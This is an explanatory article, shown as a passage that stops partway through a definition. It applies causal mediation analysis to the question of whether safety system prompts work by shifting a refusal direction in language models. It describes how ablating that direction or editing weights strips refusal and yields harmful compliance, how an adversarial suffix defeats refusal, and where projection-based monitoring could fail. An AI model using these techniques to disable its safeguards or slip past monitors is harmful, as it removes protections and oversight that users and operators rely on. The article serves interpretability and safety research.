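# Testing whether a safety intervention works through an internal representation: direct and mediated effects in language models

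## The claim that an intervention works by moving a direction

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one small piece at a time. Developers can retrain a model to behave more safely, but they often start with a system prompt, which is cheaper. A system prompt is a block of instructions that comes before the user's message and tells the model, for example, to decline dangerous requests. It often makes the model refuse more harmful requests or give fewer risky answers.

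Researchers can also record the numbers inside the network while it processes the prompt, and some use them to explain the improvement. They argue that the prompt works because it pushes the model's internal state along a particular direction, such as one linked to refusal. Causal mediation analysis, a statistical method, makes this causal claim testable by splitting the prompt's effect into the part that passes through an intermediate quantity and the part that does not. The safety prompt is the treatment, the internal quantity is the mediator, and the measured behaviour, such as the refusal rate or the share of responses judged risky, is the outcome. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) use these terms to survey research on the insides of language models in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, and warn that finding influential components is not enough to understand a mechanism.

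### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. Each activation belongs to a particular layer and token position.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the vector at each position as a running sum, which they call the residual stream. It starts as the token's own embedding, the vector that stands for that token before any processing. Each layer reads the sum and adds its output to it, so at any depth the residual stream equals the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have contributed. One layer makes two additions to the stream xᵢ at position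 i:

- after attention: x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)
- after the MLP: xᵢ at the next layer = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

Attention carries information from earlier positions to the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

A system prompt does not change the words of the user's message, so it can only affect how the model processes them through attention to the prompt's tokens. This can happen at every layer and for every token of the message and the reply. A researcher who measures activations at one layer and one position therefore measures only a small part of the prompt's effect.

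### Directions and projections

The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. A direction is a vector d of length one in that space. Many researchers suspect that networks represent some concepts linearly, so that more of the concept means a larger displacement along one direction. The projection of an activation x on d measures this displacement. It is the dot product x · d, which is the sum of the products of the matching entries of x and d.

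As a two-dimensional example, let d = (0.6, 0.8), and let the activation be (5, 10) without a safety prompt and (8, 9) with it. The projections onto d are 11 and 12, so the prompt produces a natural shift of 1 along the direction. The whole activation moves by (3, −1), a distance of about 3.2, mostly at right angles to d. The projection measures only the movement along d and discards any other change the prompt made to the activation.

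Researchers usually find a direction by difference-in-means. They run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, average the activations within each set at a fixed layer and position, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. Dividing the result by its length gives d. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used 128 training requests of each kind. They computed one candidate vector at every layer for every token that the chat format inserts after the user's instruction. They then chose one candidate per model, using 32 further requests of each kind to test which best switched refusal off and on while otherwise changing the model little.

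### What ablation and addition established

Arditi and colleagues then edited the activations of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In one experiment, they ablated the direction d by replacing every activation x with x − (x · d)d at all layers and positions, which sets the projection onto d to zero. The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but under ablation they refused far fewer and produced unsafe text. In the other experiment, they added the original difference vector at one layer while the models answered 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse these too. For example, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga, answering that yoga could be dangerous.

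This is why the title describes refusal as "mediated by a single direction". Later work finds that refusal uses more than one direction, but the more important limit here is that the two edits do not measure how much of a given safety prompt's effect passes through the direction. They show only what happens to refusal when someone deletes the direction or adds a large amount of it. A prompt could leave the projection unchanged and make later layers more sensitive to it, so that a smaller value triggers a refusal. Ablation would still abolish refusal in that model, and addition would still induce it, even though none of the prompt's effect came from a shift along the direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same two edits, explicitly to test whether a direction is relevant to refusal "rather than to establish causal mediation".

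Arditi and colleagues report one set of figures that is relevant to system prompts, although they collected it to compare ways of breaking a model's safeguards. They altered model weights so that no component could write along the refusal direction, then counted how often the models complied with 159 harmful requests.

| Model with the direction removed | Compliance with default system prompt | Compliance without it |
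|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The Llama-2 system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and the Qwen one is minimal, though Arditi and colleagues doubt that the wording alone explains the contrast. In the Llama-2 models the projection was zero in both columns, so it cannot account for a gap of more than fifty points. Some of the prompt's protection must therefore work through another route, at least when this one has been removed. It is harder to tell whether the intact model relies on that other route, because deleting part of a network can activate a substitute. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) found refusal-related features that stay dormant until researchers suppress others.

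### Three claims and their rivals

Discussions of safety prompts tend to run three statements together:

1. The prompt moves the projection.
2. Moving the projection changes behaviour.
3. The prompt changes behaviour because it moves the projection.

Only the last is a mediation claim, and the other two can both be true while it is false.

*On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024) contains an early version of all three. Zheng and colleagues gave eight chat models 100 harmful and 100 harmless "how to" questions, with and without each of three safety prompts. The prompts often worked well. For example, they cut orca-2's compliance with the harmful questions from 54% to 2 or 3%. Zheng and colleagues also fitted a direction along which refusal becomes more probable, and found that the prompts usually moved the questions' representations partly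 along it. They concluded that safety prompts push queries in a "higher-refusal" direction and "consequently" raise refusal.

The "consequently" goes beyond the measurements. In this analysis Zheng and colleagues recorded activations and responses but did not edit any activations, so they could tell that the shift and the refusals occurred together, but not whether one caused the other. The inference is weaker still because of where they measured. They recorded the vector at the last input token after the top layer, and the model computes the first word of its reply directly from that vector. The vector will therefore differ between a model about to refuse and one about to comply, however the prompt caused the refusal.

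Even the modest claim that safety prompts move the projection needs its own evidence. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) used a similarity score for whole layers to compare the activations of 17 models under 20 system prompts. Prompts that assigned a persona substantially changed about 50% of layers. Safety prompts changed about 7%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the effect of near-empty prompts. This makes it unlikely that safety prompts reorganise how the models process everyday queries, but it does not settle whether they move the projection on harmful ones. The 100 test queries were general, and the score subtracts the average activation across tokens before comparing activations. A prompt that shifted every token by the same amount along the refusal direction would therefore leave the score at its maximum.

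Suppose, though, that a prompt does shift the projection and behaviour does improve. Three explanations compete with mediation.

The shift may be a by-product of the intervention rather than the cause of the improvement. A prompt full of words about danger and refusal could raise the projection because those words resemble the harmful requests used to derive the direction, while something else in the prompt changes the behaviour. If so, undoing the shift would not remove the improvement.

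The prompt may also act by another route, even if shifting activations along the direction can change behaviour. The shift that the prompt itself produces might be too small to matter, or might occur at positions that have little influence on the reply. Much larger artificial shifts would then change behaviour without explaining how the prompt does. It is also possible for part of the prompt's effect to pass through the projection onto the direction while the rest bypasses it.

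The model may instead need both the shift and the rest of the prompt. For instance, a higher projection might make the model hesitate over a request, while the prompt contains the rule that it should refuse when it hesitates. Adding the shift without the prompt would then have little effect, but removing it with the prompt in place would have a large one. Someone who ran only one of these experiments would misjudge how much the direction matters.

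Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, tested the statements separately. Their treatment was a protocol, developed with clinicians, for answering people who disclose suicidal thoughts, where refusing to engage can itself be unsafe. The protocol lowered the projection on a general refusal direction in the two models that refused most. Ablating the direction reduced refusal. When Goel and colleagues kept the protocol but restored the projection it had removed, refusals returned in one of the two models, yet its responses remained far less risky than they had been without the protocol. A mediation claim therefore has to specify the outcome as well as the direction, because the same shift can account for part of a prompt's effect on one outcome and little of its effect on another.

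### What depends on the answer

If a prompt's whole benefit passes through one projection, a developer could in principle replace the prompt with steering, which adds the shift directly to the activations. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) tried to build such replacements. They found that prompts act strongly on some tokens and barely on others, whereas common steering methods add the same amount everywhere. Their own method learns one direction per layer and computes a separate strength for each token. At equal coherence, the best version outperformed prompting on persona traits such as sycophancy, slightly in two models and clearly in a third. Format instructions were harder to replace, and on Gemma-2-9B the prompt achieved 85.7% compliance while the best steering method achieved 71.9%. For several types of instruction, a single direction could hardly approximate the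 prompt's effect on the activations.

Successful imitation would not prove mediation either, because steering can produce the same behaviour as a prompt without reproducing the prompt's internal effect. When Heyman and Vandeputte steered at a single layer, the activations at that layer ended up further from the prompted ones than without steering, although later layers partly corrected this. Matching the behaviour may be enough for an engineer who only wants that behaviour, but it is poor evidence about how the prompt works.

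Monitoring depends more heavily on the mediation claim. An operator might watch the projection in a deployed model and treat a drop as a sign that the safeguard has failed. Arditi and colleagues' study of an adversarial suffix, text that an attacker appends to a harmful request to defeat refusal, offers some support for this. In the one small model they examined, the suffix reduced the activations' alignment with the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, so monitoring that alignment would have detected the attack. But if a prompt protects through another mechanism, that mechanism can fail while the projection stays high. The direction may also change with context. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the same trait is represented differently depending on the persona a prompt has induced, and that the effectiveness of monitoring probes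 varies as a result. A projection on a direction taken from the default assistant could therefore become unreliable in the unusual conversations an operator most wants to monitor.

If a prompt simply raises the refusal projection on every request, its benefit should carry over to untested harmful requests, but it should also cause refusals of untested harmless ones. Behavioural results are consistent with this. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports that prompts change how readily models refuse more than how well they separate safe requests from unsafe ones. In the experiments of Zheng and colleagues, llama-2-chat complied with none of the harmful questions even without a safety prompt, and adding its default safety prompt raised refusals of harmless questions from 4% to 21%. However, other mechanisms that make a model more cautious across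 the board would produce the same pattern.

Mueller and colleagues use an example to show that it matters why a model refuses. One model might refuse a request because it represents the request as toxic, and another because the request mentions a demographic group that often appears in toxic text. The two could score identically on a test set, but only the first is likely to behave well outside it. Showing that a prompt acts through a direction narrows the possibilities, but the direction might still track either toxicity or mentions of the group. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge a similar uncertainty about their own direction. They call it a refusal direction because of what it does, and allow that it could represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing with a simple name.

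## Total, direct, indirect and interaction effects

In normal use, a safety prompt and the shift it produces always occur together. To find out how much of the prompt's effect passes through the shift, a researcher has to consider what the model would do with one but not the other.

Let t be 0 without the prompt and 1 with it, and let M(t) be the projection that the model reaches under t. Y(t, M(s)) is then the outcome under treatment t when the projection takes the value it would have had under treatment s. For a single request, the outcome might be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies, and the average over many requests is the refusal rate. There are four combinations:

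| Outcome | Prompt | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Y(0, M(0)) | absent | its value without the prompt |
| Y(0, M(1)) | absent | its value with the prompt |
| Y(1, M(0)) | present | its value without the prompt |
| Y(1, M(1)) | present | its value with the prompt |

Y(0, M(0)) and Y(1, M(1)) describe ordinary behaviour, while the two mixed outcomes are counterfactual. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, point out that nobody observes the mixed outcomes in studies of people without further assumptions. In a model, activation patching can produce them by running the same request again. The notation also assumes that the outcome depends on the mediator's value and not on how the mediator came to have that value, as Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010) note in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*.

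### Deriving the decomposition

The total effect is Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)). Adding and subtracting Y(1, M(0)) splits it in two:

total effect = [Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))] + [Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]

The right-hand bracket is the pure direct effect, the prompt's effect while the projection stays at its untreated value. The left-hand bracket is the total indirect effect, the part of the prompt's effect that disappears when we undo the shift in the projection but keep the prompt.

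A researcher could instead add the shift without the prompt. The resulting change, Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)), is the pure indirect effect. It equals the total indirect effect if the shift does the same work whether or not the prompt is there. If not, the difference between them is the mediated interaction:

mediated interaction = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(1)) + Y(0, M(0))

The total indirect effect is therefore the pure indirect effect plus the mediated interaction, and substituting this into the split above gives

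total effect = pure indirect effect + pure direct effect + mediated interaction

This holds arithmetically for any four numbers, so no experiment can refute it. The only possible experimental error is in measuring the numbers.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, gives an example with invented data. A training programme raises the share of students who do more than three hours of homework a week from 40% to 75%. Among students in the programme, 80% of those who do the homework pass the exam and 40% of the others do. Outside the programme the pass rates are 30% and 20%. If nothing else influences both homework and exam results, weighting the pass rates by the shares gives the four outcomes:

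- Y(0, M(0)) = 0.40 × 30% + 0.60 × 20% = 24%
- Y(0, M(1)) = 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 20% = 27.5%
- Y(1, M(0)) = 0.40 × 80% + 0.60 × 40% = 56%
- Y(1, M(1)) = 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%

The total effect of 46 percentage points consists of a pure indirect effect of 3.5, a pure direct effect of 32 and a mediated interaction of 10.5. The interaction is positive because homework helps students in the programme more than it helps students outside it.

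### Who named what

The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland defined the pure direct effect and the total indirect effect in 1992. They recognized that an experiment on people could not generally measure these effects, even if it controlled both treatment and mediator. According to Judea Pearl, researchers then abandoned the subject for nine years. Interest returned after *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) set out conditions under which ordinary data are enough to estimate these effects. Pearl kept the 1992 definition of the direct effect but changed "pure" to "natural", as *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) recounts. In 2013 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele separated out the mediated interaction as a third component.

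"Natural indirect effect" now has two meanings. Pearl uses it for the effect of adding the mediator's shift without the treatment, while VanderWeele uses it for the effect of removing that shift under the treatment.

| Comparison | Pure/total name | Pearl's name | VanderWeele's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | pure indirect effect | natural indirect effect | pure indirect effect |
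| Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) | total indirect effect | total effect minus natural direct effect | natural indirect effect |
| Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) | pure direct effect | natural direct effect | pure direct effect |

Imai, Keele and Yamamoto apply the term to both comparisons, one for each treatment level, while VanderWeele and Pearl each use it more narrowly. VanderWeele's usage makes the direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect. Pearl objects that it does so by definition, and that the resulting indirect effect does not describe the same change, from no treatment to treatment, as the direct effect.

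The term "natural indirect effect" is also ambiguous in research on language models, so a reader who finds one reported for a refusal direction has to check which experiment produced it. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) follows VanderWeele's usage because researchers who patch transformers more often remove a component's contribution than add it. The words "pure" and "total" remove the ambiguity. The pure indirect effect is the change produced by adding the shift without the prompt, and the total indirect effect is the change that disappears when the shift is undone with the prompt present.

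### Two threshold cases

The two indirect effects can differ completely, even in a simple mechanism. Suppose a model refuses when the sum of two numbers exceeds a threshold. One number is the projection, and the other represents everything else that the prompt changes. Both are 0 without the prompt and 0.6 with it.

| | Sum | Refusal needs more than 1 | Refusal needs more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
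| Y(0, M(0)) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y(0, M(1)) | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Y(1, M(0)) | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Y(1, M(1)) | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Pure indirect effect | | 0 | 1 |
| Pure direct effect | | 0 | 1 |
| Mediated interaction | | 1 | −1 |
| Total indirect effect | | 1 | 0 |
| Total effect | | 1 | 1 |

When refusal needs a sum above 1, neither change is enough alone, so adding only the shift doesn't produce refusal, and undoing it removes refusal. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* includes a medical example with the same structure, from Pearl and the writer Dana Mackenzie. A drug activates proteins in the body and then attacks a disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the treatment works.

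When the threshold for refusal is only 0.5, either change is enough. Adding the shift without the prompt has the same effect as the full prompt, but removing the shift with the prompt in place changes nothing, because the rest of the prompt keeps the sum above the threshold. The two pure effects add up to 2, and the interaction of −1 corrects for the double counting.

Adding the shift and removing it therefore measure different effects. In Pearl's wording, the pure indirect effect is the part of the total that mediation explains, and the total indirect effect is the part owed to mediation. A developer who wants to replace the prompt with steering needs the pure indirect effect, because the shift has to be sufficient without the prompt. Someone worried that an attack will push the projection back down needs the total indirect effect, because the prompt will still be present during the attack.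 In the 0.5 case, steering would work without the prompt, and the attack would fail with the prompt in place.

The interaction is informative, even if an experiment that avoids it might seem tidier. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, use three hypothetical examples to argue that clinicians already recognise this kind of interaction under other names, and that it differs from pure mediation. For a safety prompt, a positive interaction suggests that the shift and the rest of the prompt depend on each other, and a negative one that they are partly redundant.

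The same prompt can produce a positive interaction on one request and a negative interaction on another. If the threshold stays at 1 but the request is already more suspicious, so that the sum starts at 0.5, the four sums become 0.5, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.7. The outcomes then change from 0, 0, 0, 1 to 0, 1, 1, 1, and the interaction changes from 1 to −1. If half the test requests start at 0 and half at 0.5, the average outcomes are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so the average interaction is zero even though every request has an interaction of 1 or −1. A researcher who can compute the four outcomes for each request should look at the distribution of the interactions as well as their mean.

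### Percent mediated

Many mediation studies report the "percent mediated", the share of the total effect that passes through the mediator. When there is interaction, this share does not behave like a proportion of a whole.

The mediated share of the total effect depends on which indirect effect is used as the numerator. In the homework example, the total indirect effect is 14 of the 46 points, or 30.4%, and the pure indirect effect is 3.5 points, or 7.6%. Both figures are correct. About 30% of the improvement would be lost if the programme stopped stimulating homework, but extra homework without the programme would produce less than 8% of it. In the threshold cases, changing the numerator changes the share from 0% to 100%.

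The choice of baseline has the same consequence. If an analyst of the homework data treats the programme as the starting point and its withdrawal as the treatment, the pure indirect effect becomes 30.4% of the total effect instead of 7.6%, even though the data are the same. Safety prompts add a further difficulty because the baseline could be no system prompt or a neutral one of similar length, and each comparison has its own natural shift and total effect.

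Nor does the percentage have to lie between 0 and 100, because direct and indirect effects can oppose each other. Pearl's 2001 paper recalls a classic example, a contraceptive pill suspected of causing thrombosis directly while also preventing some cases by preventing pregnancies, which themselves raise the risk. A safety prompt could work against itself in a similar way if it also urged the model to be helpful. Suppose there is no interaction:

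| Effect of the shift on refusal | Effect of the rest of the prompt | Total effect | Percent mediated |
|---|---|---|---|
| +30 points | −10 points | +20 points | 150% |
| −10 points | +30 points | +20 points | −50% |
| +30 points | −29 points | +1 point | 3,000% |

The last row also shows that the ratio is unstable when the total effect is small. One more refusal in a hundred requests would double the total effect and halve the percentage, while one fewer would reduce the total effect to zero and leave the percentage undefined. Readers can learn much more from the four average outcomes, reported with their uncertainty, than from the percentage, and can use them to compute whichever percentage they want.

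### Probability or log-odds

Interaction also depends on the units of the outcome. A common alternative to the probability p of refusal is its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at a probability of 50% and has no upper or lower limit. Suppose that the shift adds 2 to the log-odds of refusal and the rest of the prompt adds another 2, whatever the request. On the log-odds scale there is no interaction, and each part always contributes exactly half of the total. On the probability scale, the result depends on how likely refusal was to begin with:

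| Log-odds without the prompt | −4 | −2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal without prompt or shift | 1.8% | 11.9% | 50.0% |
| Refusal with the shift alone | 11.9% | 50.0% | 88.1% |
| Refusal with the prompt, shift undone | 11.9% | 50.0% | 88.1% |
| Refusal with the prompt and its shift | 50.0% | 88.1% | 98.2% |
| Mediated interaction, in points | +28.0 | 0 | −28.0 |
| Pure indirect effect as share of total | 21% | 50% | 79% |
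| Total indirect effect as share of total | 79% | 50% | 21% |

The mechanism is the same in all three columns. The interaction arises because the same change in log-odds shifts the probability a lot near 50% but very little near 0% or 100%. Two studies of the same prompt could therefore report interactions of opposite sign only because one used blatantly harmful requests and the other used borderline ones.

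Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that, for transformers generally, the interaction is zero when the outcome measure responds additively to the component and to everything that bypasses it. Changing the measure can create or remove this additivity. In the threshold cases, the sum is additive (0, 0.6, 0.6, 1.2), and the interaction appears only when the researcher records whether the model refused. Relabelling "refused" and "complied" would not remove the interaction, because three of the four outcomes are identical and the other one differs.

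*Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (Nguyen, Schmid and colleagues, 2022) defines its effects as differences in means but allows other scales, such as ratios. For safety prompts, the choice of scale depends on the purpose. Log-odds are better for testing whether two influences combine additively inside the model. The refusal rate is what users and attackers encounter, so a claim about how much safer a prompt makes a system should use it, even if this means more interaction between the influences. Log-odds are also awkward in practice because they are infinite when the model always or never refuses, and because converting an average refusal rate into log-odds gives a different result from averaging the log-odds of individual requests.

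### Fixing the projection at one value

All the effects so far use projections that the model itself produces, with or without the prompt. It is often easier to set the projection to the same value m for every request and measure what the prompt still does. The result is the controlled direct effect:

CDE(m) = Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)

With the refusal direction ablated, the default system prompt made a 57-point difference in Llama-2 7B. This is a controlled direct effect, because ablation sets m = 0.

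A controlled direct effect can differ sharply from the pure direct effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The pure direct effect is zero, because it holds aspirin at its untreated level of none. If the patient gets aspirin in both conditions, the drug works and the controlled direct effect is nonzero. Pearl calls the controlled effect prescriptive because it suits a doctor deciding whether to prescribe aspirin to everyone. He calls the pure effect descriptive because it concerns what patients do when left to themselves. A controlled direct effect is the right quantity for a developer who plans to clamp the projection in a deployed model, but it is less informative about how the prompt works in an unaltered model.

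Subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect need not give the indirect effect. In the homework example, the programme raises the pass rate by 20 points among students who do no extra homework and by 50 points among those who do. Subtracting these from the total effect of 46 points leaves 26 or −4, depending on the level at which the analyst fixes homework, but the true indirect effects are 3.5 and 14 points.

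Subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect can give a nonzero indirect effect even when the treatment does not change the mediator. Consider again the prompt that only makes a model more sensitive to its projection. Suppose the projection is 1 with or without the prompt, and the prompt lowers the threshold for refusal from 1.5 to 0.5. The model refuses only with the prompt, so the total effect is 1. After ablation, the projection is 0 and the model complies in both conditions, so the controlled direct effect is 0. Subtraction therefore attributes the entire effect to the projection, although M(1) equals M(0) and both indirect effects are zero.

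The missing piece is a second kind of interaction. VanderWeele's later four-way decomposition, which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives in a form that also suits mediators with many possible values, splits the pure direct effect into the controlled direct effect and a reference interaction:

reference interaction = [Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))] − [Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)]

The reference interaction measures how much the prompt's direct effect changes when the projection moves from the chosen value m to its untreated value. Subtracting CDE(m) from the total effect leaves the pure indirect effect, the mediated interaction and the reference interaction. Only the first two require the prompt to move the projection. In the model with the lowered threshold, the reference interaction is 1 and the other two terms are 0.

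No choice of m gives a controlled indirect effect. Fixing the projection blocks the route through it, but as Pearl explains, no variable can be fixed to block the direct route and leave the indirect one open. Nguyen and colleagues count one controlled direct effect for each mediator value, two natural direct effects, and no controlled indirect effects.

Subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect gives the indirect effect when the treatment has the same direct effect at every value of the mediator. *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates* (Kaufman and colleagues, 2004) constructs such a case by excluding every individual in whom treatment and mediator act in synergy. The total effect is 0.5646 and the controlled direct effect is 0.3793 at both mediator values, so the true indirect effect is the difference, 0.1853. With a language model,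 a researcher can look for violations by fixing the projection at several values across its natural range and measuring the prompt's effect at each. Subtraction is invalid if the effect varies. Even if the average effect stays constant, the researcher still has to check individual requests, because opposite interactions can cancel in the average.

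## Inferring mediation when the activations are only measured

Many researchers record projections and responses without editing any activations, as Zheng and colleagues did with eight chat models. They never see the two mixed outcomes, but they can still estimate direct and indirect effects if they assume that some observed responses can stand in for the missing ones. This is the usual approach in medicine and social science, where experimenters can rarely set a mediator, and statisticians in those fields have worked out what it requires.

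### Sequential ignorability and the mediation formula

Imai, Keele and Yamamoto call their set of assumptions sequential ignorability. Let T be the treatment that a request actually received, and let X be whatever the researcher knows about the request that the prompt cannot change, such as its topic or a rating of its harmfulness. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and a vertical bar means "among cases with". For t and t′ equal to 0 or 1, and for all values m and x, the assumptions are:

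- {Y(t′, m), M(t)} ⊥ T | X = x
- Y(t′, m) ⊥ M(t) | T = t, X = x

The first line means that, among requests with the same X, the presence of the prompt is independent of how the model would respond and what its projection would be. The second means that, among requests with the same X and the same prompt condition, the projection varies as if it were assigned at random. Sequential ignorability also requires every treatment and every mediator value to have some chance of occurring at each x (positivity).

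Pearl's conditions from 2001 are slightly different. The researcher must be able to work out the distributions of Y(t, m) and M(s) separately, and must assume

Y(t, m) ⊥ M(s) | X = x

even when t and s differ. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto show that their assumptions imply Pearl's. The two sets are equivalent when the researcher has randomised the treatment and wants both indirect effects. They find their own version easier to judge, because people can ask whether a mediator is "effectively randomly assigned" more easily than whether two hypothetical quantities are independent. Ogburn and VanderWeele (2014), in *Causal Diagrams for Interference*, break the requirements into four: no confounding between treatment and outcome, none between treatment and mediator, none between mediator and outcome, and Pearl's independence condition.

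Under these assumptions the mediation formula gives all four average outcomes:

E[Y(t, M(s))] = Σₓ Σₘ E[Y | T = t, M = m, X = x] · Pr(M = m | T = s, X = x) · Pr(X = x)

To estimate how the prompted model would behave with unprompted projections, an analyst takes the prompted model's refusal rate at each projection value and weights it by how often that value occurs without the prompt. The homework example used the same weighting. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, set out the proof in a form that shows where each assumption enters. Leaving out X for brevity:

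1. E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σₘ E[Y(1, m) | M(0) = m] · Pr(M(0) = m), by the ordinary rules of probability.
2. This equals Σₘ E[Y(1, m)] · Pr(M(0) = m) if Y(1, m) is independent of M(0).
3. This equals Σₘ E[Y | T = 1, M = m] · Pr(M = m | T = 0) if there is no confounding and observed values match the corresponding potential ones.

If the mediator has only two values, say a low and a high projection, the total indirect effect is a product of two differences:

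[Pr(M = 1 | T = 1) − Pr(M = 1 | T = 0)] × [E(Y | M = 1, T = 1) − E(Y | M = 0, T = 1)]

Many researchers use linear regression instead, following the psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny. They fit M = α₂ + β₂T + ε₂ and Y = α₃ + β₃T + γM + ε₃, and take β₂γ as the indirect effect. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto prove that this is correct under sequential ignorability if the linear equations hold. The equations have no interaction between T and M, so the pure and total indirect effects are equal. If a term κTM is added to the second equation, the pure indirect effect is β₂γ and the total indirect effect is β₂(γ + κ). Baron and Kenny's preliminary step of looking for evidence of a total effect is unnecessary because direct and indirect effects can cancel.

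### Confounding by the request itself

A researcher can satisfy the first line of sequential ignorability by assigning the prompt to requests at random or by running every request with and without it. Either method identifies the prompt's effects on refusal and on the projection, but not the projection's effect on refusal, because the researcher has not randomised the projection.

The obvious confounder is how harmful the request is. A request for bomb-making instructions tends to have a high projection and to be refused, whatever the system prompt. Difference-in-means makes the confounding worse because it defines the direction by contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones.

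Suppose that half the requests are clearly harmful and half are borderline, and that within each half, refusal does not depend on the projection.

| | Blatant | Borderline | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| High projection without the prompt | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| High projection with the prompt | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Refusal without the prompt | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| Refusal with the prompt | 100% | 20% | 60% |

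The prompt directly raises the refusal rate by 30 points, and none of the increase passes through the projection. An analyst who did not record harmfulness would see the prompted model refuse 80% of requests with a high projection and 30% of those with a low one, because blatantly harmful requests make up three quarters of the first group and an eighth of the second. The prompt makes high projections 40 points more common, so the mediation formula gives a total indirect effect of 0.4 × 50 = 20 points. Two thirds of the increase would therefore appear to pass through a projection that has no effect on refusal. If the analyst separates the blatantly harmful requests from the rest, the refusal rate does not vary with the projection within either group, and the estimated indirect effect is zero.

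A harmfulness rating accounts for some of the confounding, but real requests with the same rating still differ in topic, wording and resemblance to the examples on which developers trained the model to refuse. Social scientists face the same problem when the mediator is an attitude. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto reanalysed an experiment in which 136 students watched one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One report presented the rally as a matter of free speech, the other as a threat to public order. The experimenters suspected that the reports changed tolerance of the Klan by changing how much students cared about public order. They had assigned the reports at random, but a student's political ideology could still influence both attitudes.

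Statistical tests offer limited help. *Testing Identification in Mediation and Dynamic Treatment Models* (Huber, Kloiber and Lafférs, 2024) derives a test that needs one instrument for the treatment and another for the mediator. Each instrument is an additional variable that is supposed to affect the outcome only through the treatment or mediator it belongs to. If the mediator's instrument still predicts the outcome after accounting for treatment, mediator and covariates, then either the instrument is invalid or confounding remains. For a safety prompt, the mediator's instrument would have to be a feature of the request that shifts the projection and has no other influence on refusal. Such a feature is hard to find because almost any change in wording alters many activations. Passing the test would still not be enough to identify natural effects, which requires somewhat stronger conditions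 than the test checks.

### Positivity

To estimate the total indirect effect, an analyst needs prompted runs whose projections match those of comparable unprompted runs. If comparable requests have projections between 2 and 5 without the prompt and between 7 and 10 with it, no observation shows how the prompted model behaves at a projection of 4, and any regression estimate at that value is an extrapolation. The more the prompt shifts the projection, the more likely this problem becomes.

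Nguyen and colleagues point out that positivity is the only assumption researchers can check against their data. Natural effects require a weaker form of positivity than the general statement suggests. For Y(1, M(0)), the prompted runs have to cover only the mediator values that occur without the prompt at the same value of X.

With language models, positivity conflicts with the assumption that the projection is as good as random. Before the model has sampled any text, the system prompt and the request determine its activations. If X is the full text of the request, each request has exactly one projection with the system prompt and one without, so the projection lacks the variation that the formula requires. If X is coarser, projections vary within a level of X only because the requests differ, and those differences may also affect refusal. Adding covariates therefore makes confounding less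 likely but overlap harder to find.

### The recanting witness

Measuring the projection partway through the reply might avoid this conflict, because random sampling gives the same request different projections there, but the reply's opening words then confound the projection and the outcome. For example, a reply that happens to begin with an apology will probably have a high projection afterwards and also end as a refusal. The opening words cannot go into X because the prompt influences them.

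Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl showed in 2005 that variables of this kind generally make natural effects impossible to infer from observed data. Such a variable is called a recanting witness. In the definition that Ogburn and VanderWeele give, a comparison activates some causal paths and deactivates others. The pure direct effect, for instance, activates the paths from treatment to outcome that avoid the mediator. A variable W is a recanting witness if three conditions hold:

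- an activated path leads from the treatment to W
- an activated path leads from W to the outcome
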